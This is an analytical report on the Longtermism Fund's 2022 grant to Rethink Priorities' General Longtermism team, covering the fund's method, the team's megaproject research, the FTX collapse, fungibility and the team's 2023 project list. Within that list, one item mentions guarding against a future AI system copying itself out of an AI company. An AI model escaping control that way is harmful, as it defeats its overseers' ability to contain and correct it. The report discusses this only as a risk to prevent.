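# The Longtermism Fund's 2022 grant to Rethink Priorities' General Longtermism team

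## The fund and the team before the grant, January to December 2022

Longtermism is the view that improving the long-term future is a key moral priority. People who hold it usually give top priority to reducing existential risk, the risk of human extinction or of a permanent, drastic loss of humanity's potential. Standard examples of sources of this risk are pandemics, nuclear war and misaligned artificial intelligence (AI that pursues aims its makers did not intend). The view is closely associated with effective altruism, a movement of people who try to use evidence and argument to work out how to do the most good with their money and careers.

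In December 2022 the Longtermism Fund, a pooled fund for donors sympathetic to longtermism, awarded $30,000 to the General Longtermism team at the research organisation Rethink Priorities. The fund had opened in August, and this was its first round of grants. The team had existed for just under a year, and a month earlier it had lost a funder that part of its strategy depended on.

### How the Longtermism Fund worked

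Longview Philanthropy, a grantmaking organisation, and Giving What We Can, which promotes charitable giving and runs a donation platform, launched the fund on 11 August 2022. Townsend, Sim and Kit (2022) explained the reason for the launch in *Announcing the Longtermism Fund*. William MacAskill's book *What We Owe the Future* was about to come out, and they expected longtermism to become more mainstream and newcomers to want to know what to do. They thought changing careers might be the best option for many people, but that giving money was easier. They hoped that, at best, the fund would grow in the same way as GiveWell, a charity evaluator that directs hundreds of millions of dollars a year to charities.

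Donors paid into a common pool, and Longview researched and chose the grants. Giving What We Can wrote the grant reports and public updates. According to Giving What We Can's report on the first round, *Longtermism Fund* (2022), Longview drew on its general evaluation work, which takes thousands of hours a year, rather than running a separate search for the fund. From the most cost-effective opportunities, it chose those within the fund's scope. Giving What We Can explains on its page about the fund that Longview sets the size of each grant by the money in the pool and the recipient's overall needs, and sometimes relies on other funders' evaluations.

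When a reader of the launch post asked about open applications, Townsend answered that the fund would not take any at that stage. Grants therefore reflected Longview's existing opinion of organisations rather than a comparison of applicants.

The scope covered work that reduces existential and catastrophic risks, and work that promotes, improves or implements key longtermist ideas. Within that scope the fund had two tests for grantees, joined by "and/or", so that passing one was enough:

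- The organisation has a compelling and transparent case for its cost-effectiveness, one that most donors interested in longtermism will understand.
- The organisation may benefit from having a large number of donors instead of one big one. A group that promotes longtermist ideas to the public, for instance, might be more effective with broad support behind it.

The requirement that the case for a grant be understandable set the fund apart from the older Long-Term Future Fund, which mostly makes small and medium grants to individuals and early-stage organisations and suits donors who already know the field well. In the comments, Nuño Sempere suspected that the best opportunities might be too hard to explain to meet this requirement. Linch Zhang, who led the General Longtermism team at the time, replied that a skilled grantmaker can recognise a great but obscure project and forward it to another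 funder. Townsend conceded that some of the Long-Term Future Fund's smaller grants might well be more cost-effective than a typical grant from the new fund, but saw plenty of explainable work to support. That concession seems right, and it means the case for the new fund depends mostly on another of Townsend's claims, that the fund would increase the total amount of money going to longtermist work.

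Donations to the fund could also be fungible. If a large funder such as Open Philanthropy sees that an organisation has received money from the fund, it may give that organisation less, so the donor's money in effect pays for something else the large funder would support. Townsend and colleagues expected this to happen with the early grants. They thought it harmless, even good, for donors who share the large funders' values, but warned others that they might not want to give. Longview itself had ties to Open Philanthropy, which the Effective Altruism Forum's entry on *Longview Philanthropy* lists among the donors who paid for its operations.

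### Rethink Priorities and its two longtermist teams

Peter Wildeford and Marcus Davis founded Rethink Priorities in 2018 as a six-month experiment with $12,500 of their own money. By November 2022 it had 58 permanent staff and expected to spend about $7.5 million that year on animal welfare, global health, surveys and longtermism. In its report on that year's impact and funding gaps, Rethink Priorities (2022) said its Longtermism department had grown from three people to 19 since January, counting fellows and contractors.

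The department had two teams. The AI Governance and Strategy team, with 12 people, studied AI policy. The General Longtermism team, with seven, did the rest of the department's work. Its loose remit included some AI projects, so the two teams are easy to confuse. Giving What We Can's grants report names the General Longtermism team as the grant's recipient.

### The megaproject plan

Zhang, who had worked at Rethink Priorities since October 2020, began leading the team in January 2022. The team's main purpose was to speed up the creation of what it called megaprojects, meaning projects that had a decent chance of reducing existential risk at scale and could each use hundreds of millions of dollars a year. A secondary purpose was to clarify which intermediate goals longtermists should pursue. In its plans for the year, Rethink Priorities expected to begin work on one to three megaprojects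 in the near future.

The reasoning behind this makes sense only given the funding available at the time. The FTX Future Fund, a philanthropic fund financed mainly by the cryptocurrency billionaire Sam Bankman-Fried, started work in early 2022 and announced that its primary goal for the year was "bold and decisive tests of highly scalable" funding. There seemed to be more money than projects able to absorb it. Rethink Priorities wrote in November that it had set up the General Longtermism team "in large part to work with the FTX Future Fund".

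Most of what outsiders know about the team's first year comes from Zhang's review for Rethink Priorities, published on 14 December 2022. Zhang wrote it partly for potential funders and chose to describe the team's work without judging its quality. Zhang is candid about failures, but the review is still the team's own account.

Zhang set out three ways of getting a megaproject started. In the main one, "project-first", the team would find the ideas that looked best assuming an ideal founder, narrow them down to five or ten, and then recruit founders. The team could also start with a list of excellent founders and look for projects to match, or find organisations others had already created and give them operational support.

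The project-first approach needed a cheap way of discarding most ideas. Zhang called the actual process iterative and messy, and gave a tidied version of it:

1. The researchers gathered a few hundred ideas from existing lists, from conversations with experts and from their own thinking.
2. They struck out duplicates and ideas that were vague, clearly low in impact or hard to scale, which left slightly more than 100.
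3. They chose five factors and gave each a weight: impact at scale, tractability, downside risk, cost, and the team's own comparative advantage.
4. Two of them, Marie Buhl and Renan Araújo, quickly scored the ideas on these factors, with some help from colleagues.
5. They looked more closely at ideas that scored highly, that different people scored very differently, or that seemed interesting for some other reason.

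A weighted factor model typically multiplies each score by its weight and adds up the results, so a high score for impact can offset a low one for tractability. This is a crude way to judge a project with one severe danger, but it is more defensible as a way to decide what to read about next. The attention to disagreement between scorers is sensible, since a few more hours of research are most likely to change a decision where people's first guesses differ. Because the model included a factor for comparative advantage, the ranking was specific to this team, and another organisation could reasonably have ordered the same ideas differently.

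The closer look usually began with a research speedrun, a shallow study of one idea. Zhang estimated that each took about ten hours, while Buhl, who introduced the series in Rethink Priorities' *Scalable longtermist projects*, estimated 10 to 15. Fellows and a research assistant wrote the speedruns in their first months on the team. They had no special expertise in the topics, and the work also served as training. They planned at least 20 speedruns and finished 13 before the team stopped to reassess in November. The topics included prizes for AI alignment research, organisations for AI auditing and AI whistleblowing, a rapid expansion of food production in a nuclear winter, and manuals for restarting civilisation after a collapse. Buhl warned readers that the speedruns probably contained mistakes and missed important information.

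### What came of it in 2022

Several ideas led to longer research. Jam Kraprayoon, a fellow, studied the mass deployment of technologies that kill airborne pathogens indoors, especially ultraviolet-C light, and found the case for it reasonably convincing. Of all the team's research that year, this had the clearest route to people who could act on it. Kraprayoon worked with the advocacy group 1Day Sooner on a report with recommendations for funders, sent a public comment to the US Environmental Protection Agency, and ran surveys with Rethink Priorities' survey team on what Americans think of the technology. Kraprayoon's posts include an air safety report and a survey on germicidal ultraviolet light.

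Ben Snodin, the senior researcher, wrote about the strategy and risks of advanced nanotechnology, and built a database of resources on the subject with Buhl. Snodin had begun the nanotechnology work at the Future of Humanity Institute, so the team deserves credit for only part of it. Buhl also compared ways of supporting independent researchers, such as an open-ended fellowship or an organisation that would give them an institutional affiliation. Max Räuker, a fellow from February to May, studied how people come to work in AI safety and identified two recruitment ideas that seemed ready to pilot. Räuker then moved to AI governance work, and nobody pursued the pilots.

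The team also ran its own projects. Araújo co-founded Condor Camp, which looks for talented Brazilian students and introduces them to longtermist causes. It held a pilot workshop for 13 university students in Cusco, Peru. Zhang's review calls it a ten-day workshop but dates it from 29 July to 3 August, so either the length or the dates must be wrong. Rethink Priorities reported that, three months later, at least seven of the 13 had gone on to do something it considered impactful. Some founded the first effective altruism group at a Brazilian university, and some reached the final stages of other selective programmes. It is hard to know how much of this the camp caused, because there was no comparison group and the students were picked for things like medals in science olympiads. Open Philanthropy later backed the camp with a grant of $652,465, recorded in Good Ventures' *Condor Camp summer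 program for Brazilian students*.

Snodin and Claire Boine founded EA Pathfinder, which helps professionals with five or more years of experience move into work they consider more impactful. By June, according to Snodin's *Mid-career people*, they had a website offering advice. By December the project had served or was serving 110 people through career advice, coaching, mentoring and peer groups. It later took the name Successif. Snodin worked mostly on the project from April to September, then stepped back for personal reasons.

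Finding founders for other projects proved harder. Zhang had been interested for years in civilisational shelters, refuges where some people could survive a global catastrophe. In 2022 Zhang wrote scoping documents, looked for a project lead and recommended grants to two people. One of them, Tereza Fildrova, helped organise a weekend event on shelters, but no team emerged that looked like an excellent fit to lead the full project. Zhang admitted to doing "a mediocre-to-poor job" of coordinating the cheaper resilience projects. By December Zhang thought that building shelters fell below the bar for funding, partly because less money was available and partly because advanced AI seemed likely to arrive sooner.

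The search went better for an early-warning forecasting centre, an agency that would watch for pivotal moments and alert others in time to respond. Zhang published the idea in March, and a reader with experience in epidemic intelligence and forecasting, named only as Alex D, responded enthusiastically. The two met weekly to plan a project provisionally named Farpoint. At the end of the year, the project had a prospective head and was still looking for funding. A general system for matching founders with projects made almost no progress.

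Rethink Priorities created a Special Projects team at Zhang's urging, though other staff designed and built it. Special Projects gives outside projects a legal and financial home, and the General Longtermism team helped evaluate more than 20 applications for that service.

The team's work in 2022 led to no megaproject. Zhang did not claim that its other work had reduced existential risk, and expected nearly all of the work's impact, if it had any, to come after 2022 and to require much more effort.

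### Staff and costs

From 1 January to 30 November, the team did about 54.5 FTE-months of research work, where one FTE-month is a month of full-time work by one person or the equivalent. It spent about $721,000, mostly on pay. Of that total, $542,000 was direct cost and $179,000 was the team's share of operations overhead.

That comes to about five full-time people on average, but the team was much smaller in spring than in autumn. Araújo, Snodin and Räuker arrived in February, Buhl in August, and the fellows Emma Williamson, Kraprayoon and Joe O'Brien in September. By December the team had four permanent researchers and three temporary fellows. Going by these dates, the named staff account for at most about 48 of the 54.5 months. The total also includes some of the executive team's time, which probably explains much of the difference.

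### The FTX collapse

FTX, Bankman-Fried's cryptocurrency exchange, went bankrupt in November 2022. Beaty and Gamboa (2022) reported in *Facebook co-founder blames Sam Bankman-Fried's 'effective altruism' mindset for FTX troubles* that his fortune, estimated at $24 billion earlier that year, had almost entirely disappeared. The Future Fund's staff resigned and warned that the fund would probably be unable to honour many of the grants it had already promised. Reynolds (2022) reported the resignations on 11 November in *Team behind Sam Bankman-Fried's charity FTX Future Fund have quit*.

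Rethink Priorities was better prepared than it might have been, because in August its leaders had run an internal exercise on what would happen if FTX money disappeared. In *Rethink Priorities' Leadership Statement on the FTX situation*, Wildeford, Davis and colleagues said they planned no layoffs or salary cuts. But they named General Longtermism as one of three teams whose strategies had depended partly on FTX funding, both for Rethink Priorities and for others in the movement. They mainly paused further hiring for those teams, and their lawyers began looking into whether creditors could claw back past donations.

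The General Longtermism team's lost income mattered less than the loss of potential funders for the projects it planned to design, which would spend hundreds of millions of dollars a year. Zhang guessed, without rigorous analysis, that the money available to effective altruism had halved twice since the start of the year because of the crash and the fall in technology shares. Megaprojects, and research into them, therefore became a lower priority.

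The team had already been moving away from megaprojects. Zhang wrote that it had turned to smaller projects before the crash and independently of it, because cost-effective small projects were much easier to find, team members preferred them, and some people had objected to the "megaproject" label. The autumn speedruns support this account, although some suspicion is reasonable because Zhang wrote it after the money had gone. They included alignment prizes and a whistleblowing organisation, which do not need hundreds of millions a year. In the team's strategy post of the following May, Rethink Priorities (2023) likewise recalled that most of the ideas it found promising "were not really 'mega'". The crash therefore removed the official rationale for the team, but much of its work was still usable.

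In mid-December the team had enough money from sources other than FTX to operate until the end of 2023, but it had not settled on a strategy for that year. Zhang's two leading options were for the team to continue researching new longtermist projects, smaller and more cost-effective than before, or to merge into the AI Governance and Strategy team and work on reducing the chance of an AI catastrophe. Zhang still asked for donations to keep the team running longer and pay for research, but told prospective donors that without a strategy "it's hard to say exactly what your money will buy".

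## The $30,000 grant of December 2022 and the reasons given

On 20 December 2022, six days after Zhang's review of the team's year came out, Giving What We Can announced the Longtermism Fund's first four grants. The fund had received a little over $175,000 from 295 donors since August, and the grants totaled $175,000. The fund planned to pay the recipients in January 2023.

| Recipient | Grant | Share of the round | What Longview expected the money to pay for |
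| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Center for Human-Compatible Artificial Intelligence | $70,000 | 40% | Graduate students, affiliated researchers and infrastructure for their research |
| SecureBio | $60,000 | 34% | Research scientists, an air sanitisation trial and a new policy unit |
| Rethink Priorities' General Longtermism team | $30,000 | 17% | Researchers, including fellows, and research support |
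| Council on Strategic Risks, for nuclear weapons policy | $15,000 | 9% | Policy development, advocacy and fellowships |

The Center for Human-Compatible Artificial Intelligence (CHAI) is a research institute that works on aligning AI with human values and trains researchers in the field. SecureBio, led by the MIT biologist Kevin Esvelt, works on the most extreme biological risks, for example by trying to stop people from misusing DNA synthesis. The Council on Strategic Risks studies nuclear proliferation and deterrence and tries to persuade policymakers to reduce the risk of escalation.

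The average donor had given about $590, of which about $100 went to the General Longtermism team. Early copies of the announcement may have different figures, because Giving What We Can briefly posted the wrong grant sizes on the Effective Altruism Forum before correcting them.

### Why the fund spread the money across causes

For this round, the fund followed Longview's general method of choosing grants but also favored variety. Giving What We Can explained that even expert grantmakers are very unsure which risk the next donated dollar would reduce most cost-effectively. The fund therefore supported work on biosecurity, AI and nuclear war, and sized the grants to show how it might divide its money among causes in future. It expected to continue this approach unless one cause proved persistently and notably more cost-effective.

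Uncertainty alone is a weak reason to split $175,000 among several causes. A donor who wants the greatest expected benefit should give everything to the cause with the highest estimated benefit, even if that estimate is uncertain, until the good opportunities there start to run out. It seems very unlikely that $175,000 would have exhausted the good opportunities in any of these fields. Splitting the money makes more sense as a service to the fund's donors, many of whom were likely to be new to longtermism and to disagree about which risk matters most. Giving What We Can also mentioned the benefit of showing donors a range of approaches.

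On these terms the General Longtermism team was an odd choice, because it did not fit any of the three causes the fund named. Townsend and colleagues had also not mentioned it in August, when they gave four examples of organisations the fund would probably support if it were making grants that day. Of these, CHAI and the Council on Strategic Risks received grants in December, but the Johns Hopkins Center for Health Security and the Centre for the Governance of AI did not. The list was only illustrative, but donors never learned why the fund chose the team over those two.

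### Longview's reasons for choosing the team

Longview explained the grant in two sentences. It recommended supporting Rethink Priorities' "research and development work" on existential risk because the organisation's plans for studying existential risk looked promising and it had often produced "decision-relevant research" on various causes. This kind of research helps someone choose between options, such as which of two projects to fund. The money would pay for researchers, including fellows, and research support.

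The track record is the stronger reason, but most of it belonged to other parts of Rethink Priorities. Two of the clearest examples in Rethink Priorities' November review of its influence came from its global health department. Open Philanthropy had used the department's climate research and also recommended that GiveWell add weather forecasting to a study of digital advice for farmers. Rethink Priorities thought it was better established in animal welfare than elsewhere and had only really expanded its longtermist work in the past year. It also acknowledged that its impact is hard to determine because it usually works a step or two away from direct action.

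Some of that record probably carried over, since the team drew on the same management and central staff. The team also had a few achievements of its own. During 2022 Zhang served as a guest manager of the Long-Term Future Fund and recommended 16 grants on behalf of the FTX Future Fund. Zhang wrote in the review for Rethink Priorities that the team's research had helped in judging grants. Zhang and Buhl also sent a funder a first breakdown of the important questions in nuclear strategy. These are modest, but they are better evidence about this team than a study of climate policy.

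The phrase "the promise of their research directions" is harder to interpret. Giving What We Can referred readers to a recent forum post on the team's past work and future plans, evidently Zhang's review, but that review left the team's direction for 2023 open. Longview may have had in mind subjects the team had already begun to study, such as cleaning indoor air, or it may have learned more privately. It named no direction in public, so donors could not tell which ones it found promising.

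Longview's description of how the team would use the money was just as broad. The team spent most of its money on pay, so "researchers" and "research support" covered nearly everything it did. SecureBio's donors, by contrast, could ask a year later whether the air sanitisation trial had taken place.

Giving What We Can described the team more narrowly than Longview did. It wrote that the team worked on "improving strategic clarity", for example on whether and how much to invest in new longtermist causes. That had been the team's secondary purpose. The team's main purpose was to get new projects started, which "research and development" describes better. A donor who relied on Giving What We Can's description would have expected papers about priorities, but one researcher's main project was a camp for Brazilian students.

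Neither organisation mentioned AI governance in connection with the grant, and nothing in the announcement suggests that the fund was paying for the AI Governance and Strategy team's policy research. Longview's phrase "existential risk areas" is broad enough to include AI, and the General Longtermism team had studied some AI projects, but counting this as an AI governance grant would be a mistake.

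Longview published no estimate of the grant's cost-effectiveness, named no project and offered no measure of success. It gave no estimates or measures for the other three grants either. In August, Townsend had told readers that the fund would aim to explain the reasoning behind each grant. Several commenters on the forum version were pleased with how much it disclosed, but one donor hoped to see "more in-depth reasoning" for future grants.

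Longview may well have had more reasons than it published. *Grantmaking*, Longview Philanthropy's description of its current process, lists the questions its staff ask about a possible grant, including how cost-effective it is, what would happen without it and why it might fail. Staff put the answers in written reports for the philanthropists Longview advises, along with quantitative predictions and the best case against the grant. Townsend (2023), in *Evaluation report*, examined some of Longview's private reasoning and admitted that Giving What We Can had left the case against grants out of the fund's public reports. Townsend also found that Longview tended to write more about larger grants, so the analysis behind a $30,000 grant may well have been short.

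### What $30,000 could buy

From January to November 2022 the team spent about $721,000, or $65,500 a month. The grant was equal to 4% of that total and would have covered two weeks at the same rate. The team's 54.5 FTE-months of work cost about $13,200 each, so $30,000 would pay for 2.3 FTE-months, or three without the team's share of operations overhead. By December the team had seven people, up from an average of five that year, and at the same cost per person it would have spent the grant in about ten days.

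At 160 hours a month, a little over two months of one person's time is about 360 hours. Zhang estimated that a research speedrun took ten hours, so in principle this was enough time for 36 speedruns, nearly three times as many as the team finished in 2022. The real number would be much lower, because the ten hours did not include choosing topics, discussing the findings or preparing them for publication.

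Hiring a fellow is a more realistic use, and Longview mentioned it. In 2023 Rethink Priorities tried to raise money for a research fellow on the same team through Manifund, a website where people can fund projects directly. A reader asked why it needed $61,000 for a five-month contract. Snodin replied that fellows earned $69,000 a year, which comes to $28,750 for the usual five months. The rest would pay for taxes, travel, equipment, management and operations, with some left to extend the fellow's contract or offer a promotion.

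The Longtermism Fund's grant would therefore have covered one fellow's salary with $1,250 left over, but not the other costs of employing that person. Because the $61,000 included money for a possible extension, the full cost of employing a fellow for five months was probably somewhat lower. Based on the team's 2022 costs, it was probably still well above $30,000, since five average FTE-months cost about $66,000, though that average includes senior staff.

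The grant looks smaller still beside the funding gap that Rethink Priorities had published in November for its whole Longtermism department, including the AI Governance and Strategy team. It estimated the gap under three plans:

- With no growth, the department needed $0.7 million, of which the grant would cover 4%.
- With growth of about 25% in 2023, it needed $1.8 million, and the grant would cover just under 2%.
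- If the organisation somewhat more than doubled over two years, the department needed $3.4 million, and the grant would cover just under 1%.

"Gap" is a slightly misleading word here, because a department could have a gap of $0.7 million and no difficulty paying its staff. These figures measured how far Rethink Priorities was from its target of beginning 2023 with enough money for 18 months, and they excluded any future income it thought it was likely to receive.

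### Whether the team needed the money in December

A donor who read Zhang's review had good reasons to wait. The team already had enough money to last until the end of 2023. Rethink Priorities had written that its Longtermism department, unlike some others, had "not been notably constrained by funding" in 2022. According to its *Financial Statements & Independent Auditor’s Report*, Rethink Priorities ended the year with $2.04 million that donors had earmarked for longtermism, besides money earmarked for AI. That would cover about two and a half years of the team's spending at its 2022 rate, although some of it may have been for other staff.

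The team also had no strategy to evaluate, and Zhang told prospective donors that it would be understandable if they preferred to wait for one. Waiting would have had little downside, because at the 2022 rate of spending, the grant would extend the team's runway only from the end of December 2023 to the middle of January 2024. The fund planned to report on its grants about every six months, so it could have looked at the team again in mid-2023, when the team would still have had months of runway.

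Zhang argued for giving immediately on the grounds that donors might "bet on us" because of the team's track record and reasoning. This is a reasonable basis for funding exploratory research, because plans for such work change quickly, as the team's plan for 2022 had, and a funder may learn more from the people than from the plan. Rethink Priorities could also cite a case where unrestricted money had been useful. It had begun studying invertebrate welfare when funders for the subject were hard to find, and could do so only because it had such money. Open Philanthropy later made a larger grant to expand that work. But this example better supports giving to Rethink Priorities without conditions than giving to one of its teams.

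Rethink Priorities also wanted a wider range of donors. It depended on a few large funders, and on a single one for some projects, and the loss of FTX money had just shown how risky that was. Large funders often left part of its budget uncovered because they trusted it to find the rest elsewhere. It argued that broader support would protect it if a major funder changed direction and give it more freedom to choose its research.

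This argument suits the Longtermism Fund, which looked for organisations that might benefit from having many donors. The team fits that description better than it fits the fund's alternative test, a compelling and transparent case for cost-effectiveness. However, the 295 people who gave through the fund were not independent supporters of the team, because Longview decided for all of them. If Longview lost interest in the team, all their money would go elsewhere.

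The case for making the grant in December rather than six months later therefore seems weak. The best arguments for it are that the fund risked little by giving such a small sum early, and that a grant so soon after the FTX collapse may have reassured the staff or other donors.

### Whether the grant added to the team's budget

Even if the $30,000 grant was well chosen, it may not have increased the General Longtermism team's budget, because another funder or Rethink Priorities itself could have responded by moving other money away from the team.

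Townsend and colleagues had warned donors to expect other funders to react this way to the early grants. Longview also advised wealthy philanthropists, so one of its clients might have paid for the work instead.

A gift restricted to the team could still have freed Rethink Priorities' unrestricted money for something else. For example, if the organisation had planned to give the team $100,000 of unrestricted money and then received $30,000 restricted to the team, it could have cut its own contribution to $70,000 and spent the difference on animal welfare. This would have respected the restriction, but the team would have gained nothing. If the organisation had planned to give the team no unrestricted money, the team would have gained the full $30,000.

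An organisation might also try to keep each team's share of the total budget constant. A gift of *d* to a team with share *s* would then raise that team's budget by *s* × *d*, and the remaining (1 − *s*) × *d* would benefit the other teams. Rethink Priorities spent $7.7 million in 2022, about a tenth of it on the General Longtermism team. Under this policy, the team would have gained only about $3,000 from the $30,000 grant, the same as if the grant had been unrestricted. The policy would work only if the team's budget already included at least $27,000 of unrestricted money that Rethink Priorities could move to other teams.

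Rethink Priorities has said that it does not treat gifts for longtermist work this way. In *Rethink Priorities’ 2023 Summary, 2024 Strategy, and Funding Gaps*, Kieran Greig (2023) told a donor that the organisation would record any restriction in its accounts and use the money only for the purpose the donor chose. Under its plans at the time, Rethink Priorities (2023) did not expect gifts for animal welfare or longtermism to change how it allocated unrestricted money, although gifts for other areas might. If donors were worried, it offered to increase the area's budget by the size of their gift. It later gave the same assurance for animal welfare and AI, and added that restricting a small gift to one project could be impractical if the project needed much more money to proceed.

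The offer to increase the budget is a good one, but outsiders cannot easily check it because they do not know what the budget would otherwise have been. It also does not stop another funder from giving less. Greig was describing plans as of November 2023, almost a year after this grant. In November 2022, Rethink Priorities had said only that it would track restrictions by cause area if donors asked, and that it most urgently needed unrestricted money.

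No public record shows whether the Longtermism Fund restricted its grant. Giving What We Can named the team as the recipient and Longview said what it expected the money to pay for, but neither mentioned a binding condition. Rethink Priorities' audited accounts divide its money at the end of 2022 into restricted and unrestricted funds without naming donors. Under its accounting rules, an unconditional grant promised in December would count towards 2022 even if the money arrived in January, so this grant could be in either total.

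The payer's records are no clearer. Giving What We Can and Longview were then both projects of a British charity, Effective Ventures. The list of grantees in its *Trustees' Report and Financial Statements* (2023) includes Rethink Priorities, but doesn't give the money's purpose or show this grant separately. Rethink Priorities probably did set the $30,000 aside for the team, but the only basis for this inference is that the announcement named the team.

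## What the team produced in 2023

The General Longtermism team began 2023 with enough money for the year but no agreed plan for using it. From November 2022 to March 2023 it mainly reviewed its strategy, though members also continued their own projects. Rethink Priorities published the outcome in a May post by Ben Snodin. The team chose the first of the two options Zhang had described in December, which was to keep looking for new longtermist projects and not merge into the AI Governance and Strategy team.

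Snodin wrote that helping people launch projects remained every member's first choice throughout about three months of exploring alternatives. This is weaker evidence than it sounds, because the team existed to find new projects. Snodin's other reasons were more substantial. Few people in effective altruism were doing this work, and Rethink Priorities had strong operations staff who could support new organisations. The work would also add variety to a department whose other team already covered AI policy.

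### The speedruns published in February

During the review, the team published three of the 13 speedruns it had written in autumn 2022. These covered protective equipment for pandemics, prizes for AI alignment research, and food production in a nuclear winter. Rethink Priorities kept the others private because some were useful only for internal decisions, some had grown into larger projects, and others were confidential or would have taken too long to prepare for publication. The researchers had written the speedruns before the FTX collapse, so the Longtermism Fund's grant cannot have paid for them.

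For *Speedrun*, Buhl (2023) spent about 15 hours studying protective equipment, focusing on a cheaper, more comfortable version of the positive-pressure suits that staff wear in the most secure biological laboratories. In a very deadly pandemic, such suits could keep essential workers at their jobs and so help prevent panic and the collapse of basic services.

Buhl first estimated the cost of developing the suit. Ten researchers at $150,000 a year each for three to ten years, plus $200,000 for prototypes, came to between $4.7 million and $15.2 million. That seemed low to her, partly because the US military research agency DARPA had paid $19.3 million for a comparable project, so she raised the range to $10–50 million, with a median of $30 million.

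To estimate the benefit, Buhl relied mainly on Andrew Snyder-Beattie and Ethan Alley, who had proposed the idea and thought it could cut catastrophic biological risk by more than 1%. If the existential risk from pandemics this century is 1% and the suits remove a hundredth of it, $30 million would buy a reduction of 0.01 percentage points. Buhl's own model gave a median cost of $27 million for the same reduction, but its 70% confidence interval ran from $1.8 million to $260 million.

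She gave the model little weight. It left out the cost of making and stockpiling the suits, and one specialist told her the main obstacle was probably low demand, in which case a better design would achieve little by itself. She concluded that the idea was promising but Rethink Priorities should not incubate it, because people with more biosecurity expertise were already working on it.

Buhl came to the same conclusion about food in Rethink Priorities' *Speedrun* on nuclear winter. She estimated that trials of foods such as seaweed and leaf protein would cost about $260 million per 0.01 percentage points of risk reduction, roughly ten times as much as the suits. That met the team's looser cost-effectiveness bar of $500 million but not its stricter one of $100 million. Both bars predate the FTX collapse.

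Joe O'Brien studied alignment prizes of tens of millions of dollars or more and was "mildly excited" about them if someone ran them especially well. O'Brien guessed that a reasonably successful prize might attract 175,000 hours of research, about 5% of all the time spent on AI safety until then. With a $1 billion prize, each hour would cost about $5,700. The main obstacle was that nobody had a question that was worth so much money and had an answer judges could clearly verify.

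None of the three studies produced a project for the team to launch. They were still a reasonable use of time, since a few days is not long to spend learning that someone else is better placed to launch a project. Buhl's two verdicts depended on the team's lack of specialist knowledge, which became a bigger problem later in the year.

### The new leader and the plan for the year

In spring the team renamed itself the Existential Security Team, a name Snodin called slightly more descriptive. Snodin replaced Zhang as its leader. Zhang wrote in a comment on the strategy post that he had never really wanted to be a manager, and had taken the job because managers seemed scarce and the team's projects important. Health problems and other personal matters had since left him less time for it. He stayed on as a researcher with his own agenda, while Snodin, Buhl, Kraprayoon and Araújo carried out the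 team's plan.

The plan divided their time from April to October into three parts:

- They would spend 65% on launching projects.
- They would spend 25% on strategic research, mostly in the second half of the year, on questions such as what kind of effective altruism movement people should want.
- They would keep 10% free for urgent opportunities and for projects that individual members cared about.

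The last category was more important than its size suggests. Snodin wrote that it would have included much of the team's 2022 work, such as Condor Camp and the research on indoor air, which were among that year's most tangible results.

The team had already scaled back its plans for new projects. In late March, Buhl (2023) wrote in *What longtermist projects would you like to see implemented?* that the team aimed to incubate two or three in 2023. In its May plan, the team promised one by the end of October. When Rethink Priorities later sought funding to hire a research fellow, the deadline had moved to the end of November.

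On 12 June, after a team retreat, Snodin announced that the four would drop the strategic research and the flexible time. They would work only on launching projects, all of them related to AI in 2023. Snodin reasoned that the programme was very ambitious for a small team and that most of the best ideas so far concerned AI. A narrower focus would also let them build expertise and contacts, and some AI projects now seemed easier to carry out because the public had become more aware of the risks.

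These are good reasons, but the change removed one argument for the original plan, which was that it would make the department's work more varied. It also made what the Longtermism Fund's donors had been told less accurate. Giving What We Can had described the team as working on "improving strategic clarity", but from June only Zhang was doing so. The team broke no published condition, but a donor who gave because of that description would have been paying mostly for other work.

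### The list of 20 projects

On 21 June Rethink Priorities published 20 project ideas that the team thought especially promising for reducing existential risk. Buhl wrote most of the post, and Kraprayoon wrote about half the descriptions. Three researchers had spent about 100 hours in total on some 300 ideas, an average of 20 minutes each:

1. They gathered the ideas, about 80% of them from people outside the team.
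2. They scored each idea in about two minutes, using an improved version of the 2022 scoring model.
3. They asked one or two trusted people in each field to comment on the leading ideas.
4. One researcher spent about half an hour on each of the top 30, and another checked the reasoning.
5. They removed sensitive projects and chose 20 to publish, with five tentative favourites.

The team spent at most about an hour on each idea. Based on its experience in late 2022, it estimated a 40% chance that it would drop any given idea after another five to ten hours of research. At that rate, it could expect to drop about eight of the 20 ideas, including two of its five favourites.

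Eleven of the 20 ideas were specifically about AI, and so were four of the five favourites:

- **Security at AI companies.** A project could direct top security specialists to leading AI companies, to stop thieves from stealing powerful models and to make it harder for a future AI system to copy itself elsewhere.
- **Coordination between AI companies.** Competition makes it hard for a company to slow down and check that a model is safe. Others were already drafting common standards, so the team saw a gap in bringing companies together to adopt them.
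- **Field building for AI policy.** This meant preparing more people to work on AI policy in government, especially in the United States.
- **Moving researchers into AI safety.** The team thought there might be 300 people making AI more capable for every one making it safer. High salaries or ready-made research projects might persuade some to switch.
- **Markets for biodefence technology.** Makers of germ-killing ultraviolet lamps had few customers. Finding buyers before a pandemic, perhaps among factory farms, could keep these firms in business and bring down prices.

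The policy idea resembles the project the team later tried to launch. Most existing programmes helped people who were early in their careers but already fairly committed to the field. The team saw room for programmes that reached people sooner, such as mentoring for undergraduates, and for programmes aimed at conservatives or kept separate from effective altruism. It warned that a badly run project could spread harmful ideas or damage the reputation of people working on AI safety. A reader who knew British policy work objected that getting people into government jobs has little point unless they are given something to push for. The team replied that a project should also equip them with the right knowledge and skills, which answers only part of the objection.

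Another AI idea, which did not make the top five, was to develop better technology for monitoring and evaluating AI systems. Many proposals for governing AI assume that a regulator can find out who is training large models and that outsiders can test them. The team suggested chips with tracking features to help identify who is training large models, and tools that would let auditors examine a model with less risk of copies spreading. It argued that having this technology sooner could matter even if companies would eventually build it unprompted.

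Some of the list soon went out of date. After leading AI companies announced the Frontier Model Forum, an industry safety body, someone replying on the team's behalf conceded that coordination between companies had probably become less neglected and less tractable.

Snodin later doubted the scoring method. In December, Snodin recalled that the scores had differed little from the researchers' first intuitions, and that the researchers had understood little about each project when they scored it. Snodin thought it would have been better to learn in depth what experienced people in AI risk believed, or to study one area well before looking for projects in it. This criticism seems right, because two minutes of scoring cannot add much knowledge. The researchers also asked specialists only after the first cut, so the specialists mostly saw ideas the generalists already liked.

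### How the incubation programme worked out

*Existential Security Incubation*, Rethink Priorities' web page for prospective founders, described the team's plan to research project ideas, find founders for the best ones, and then support those founders with things like seed funding, advice and administration. On 19 December, Snodin (2023) reported the team's progress in *Incubating AI x-risk projects* ("x-risk" is short for existential risk). Of the 300 ideas, the team had seriously considered 19, looked for founders for four, and found one founding team.

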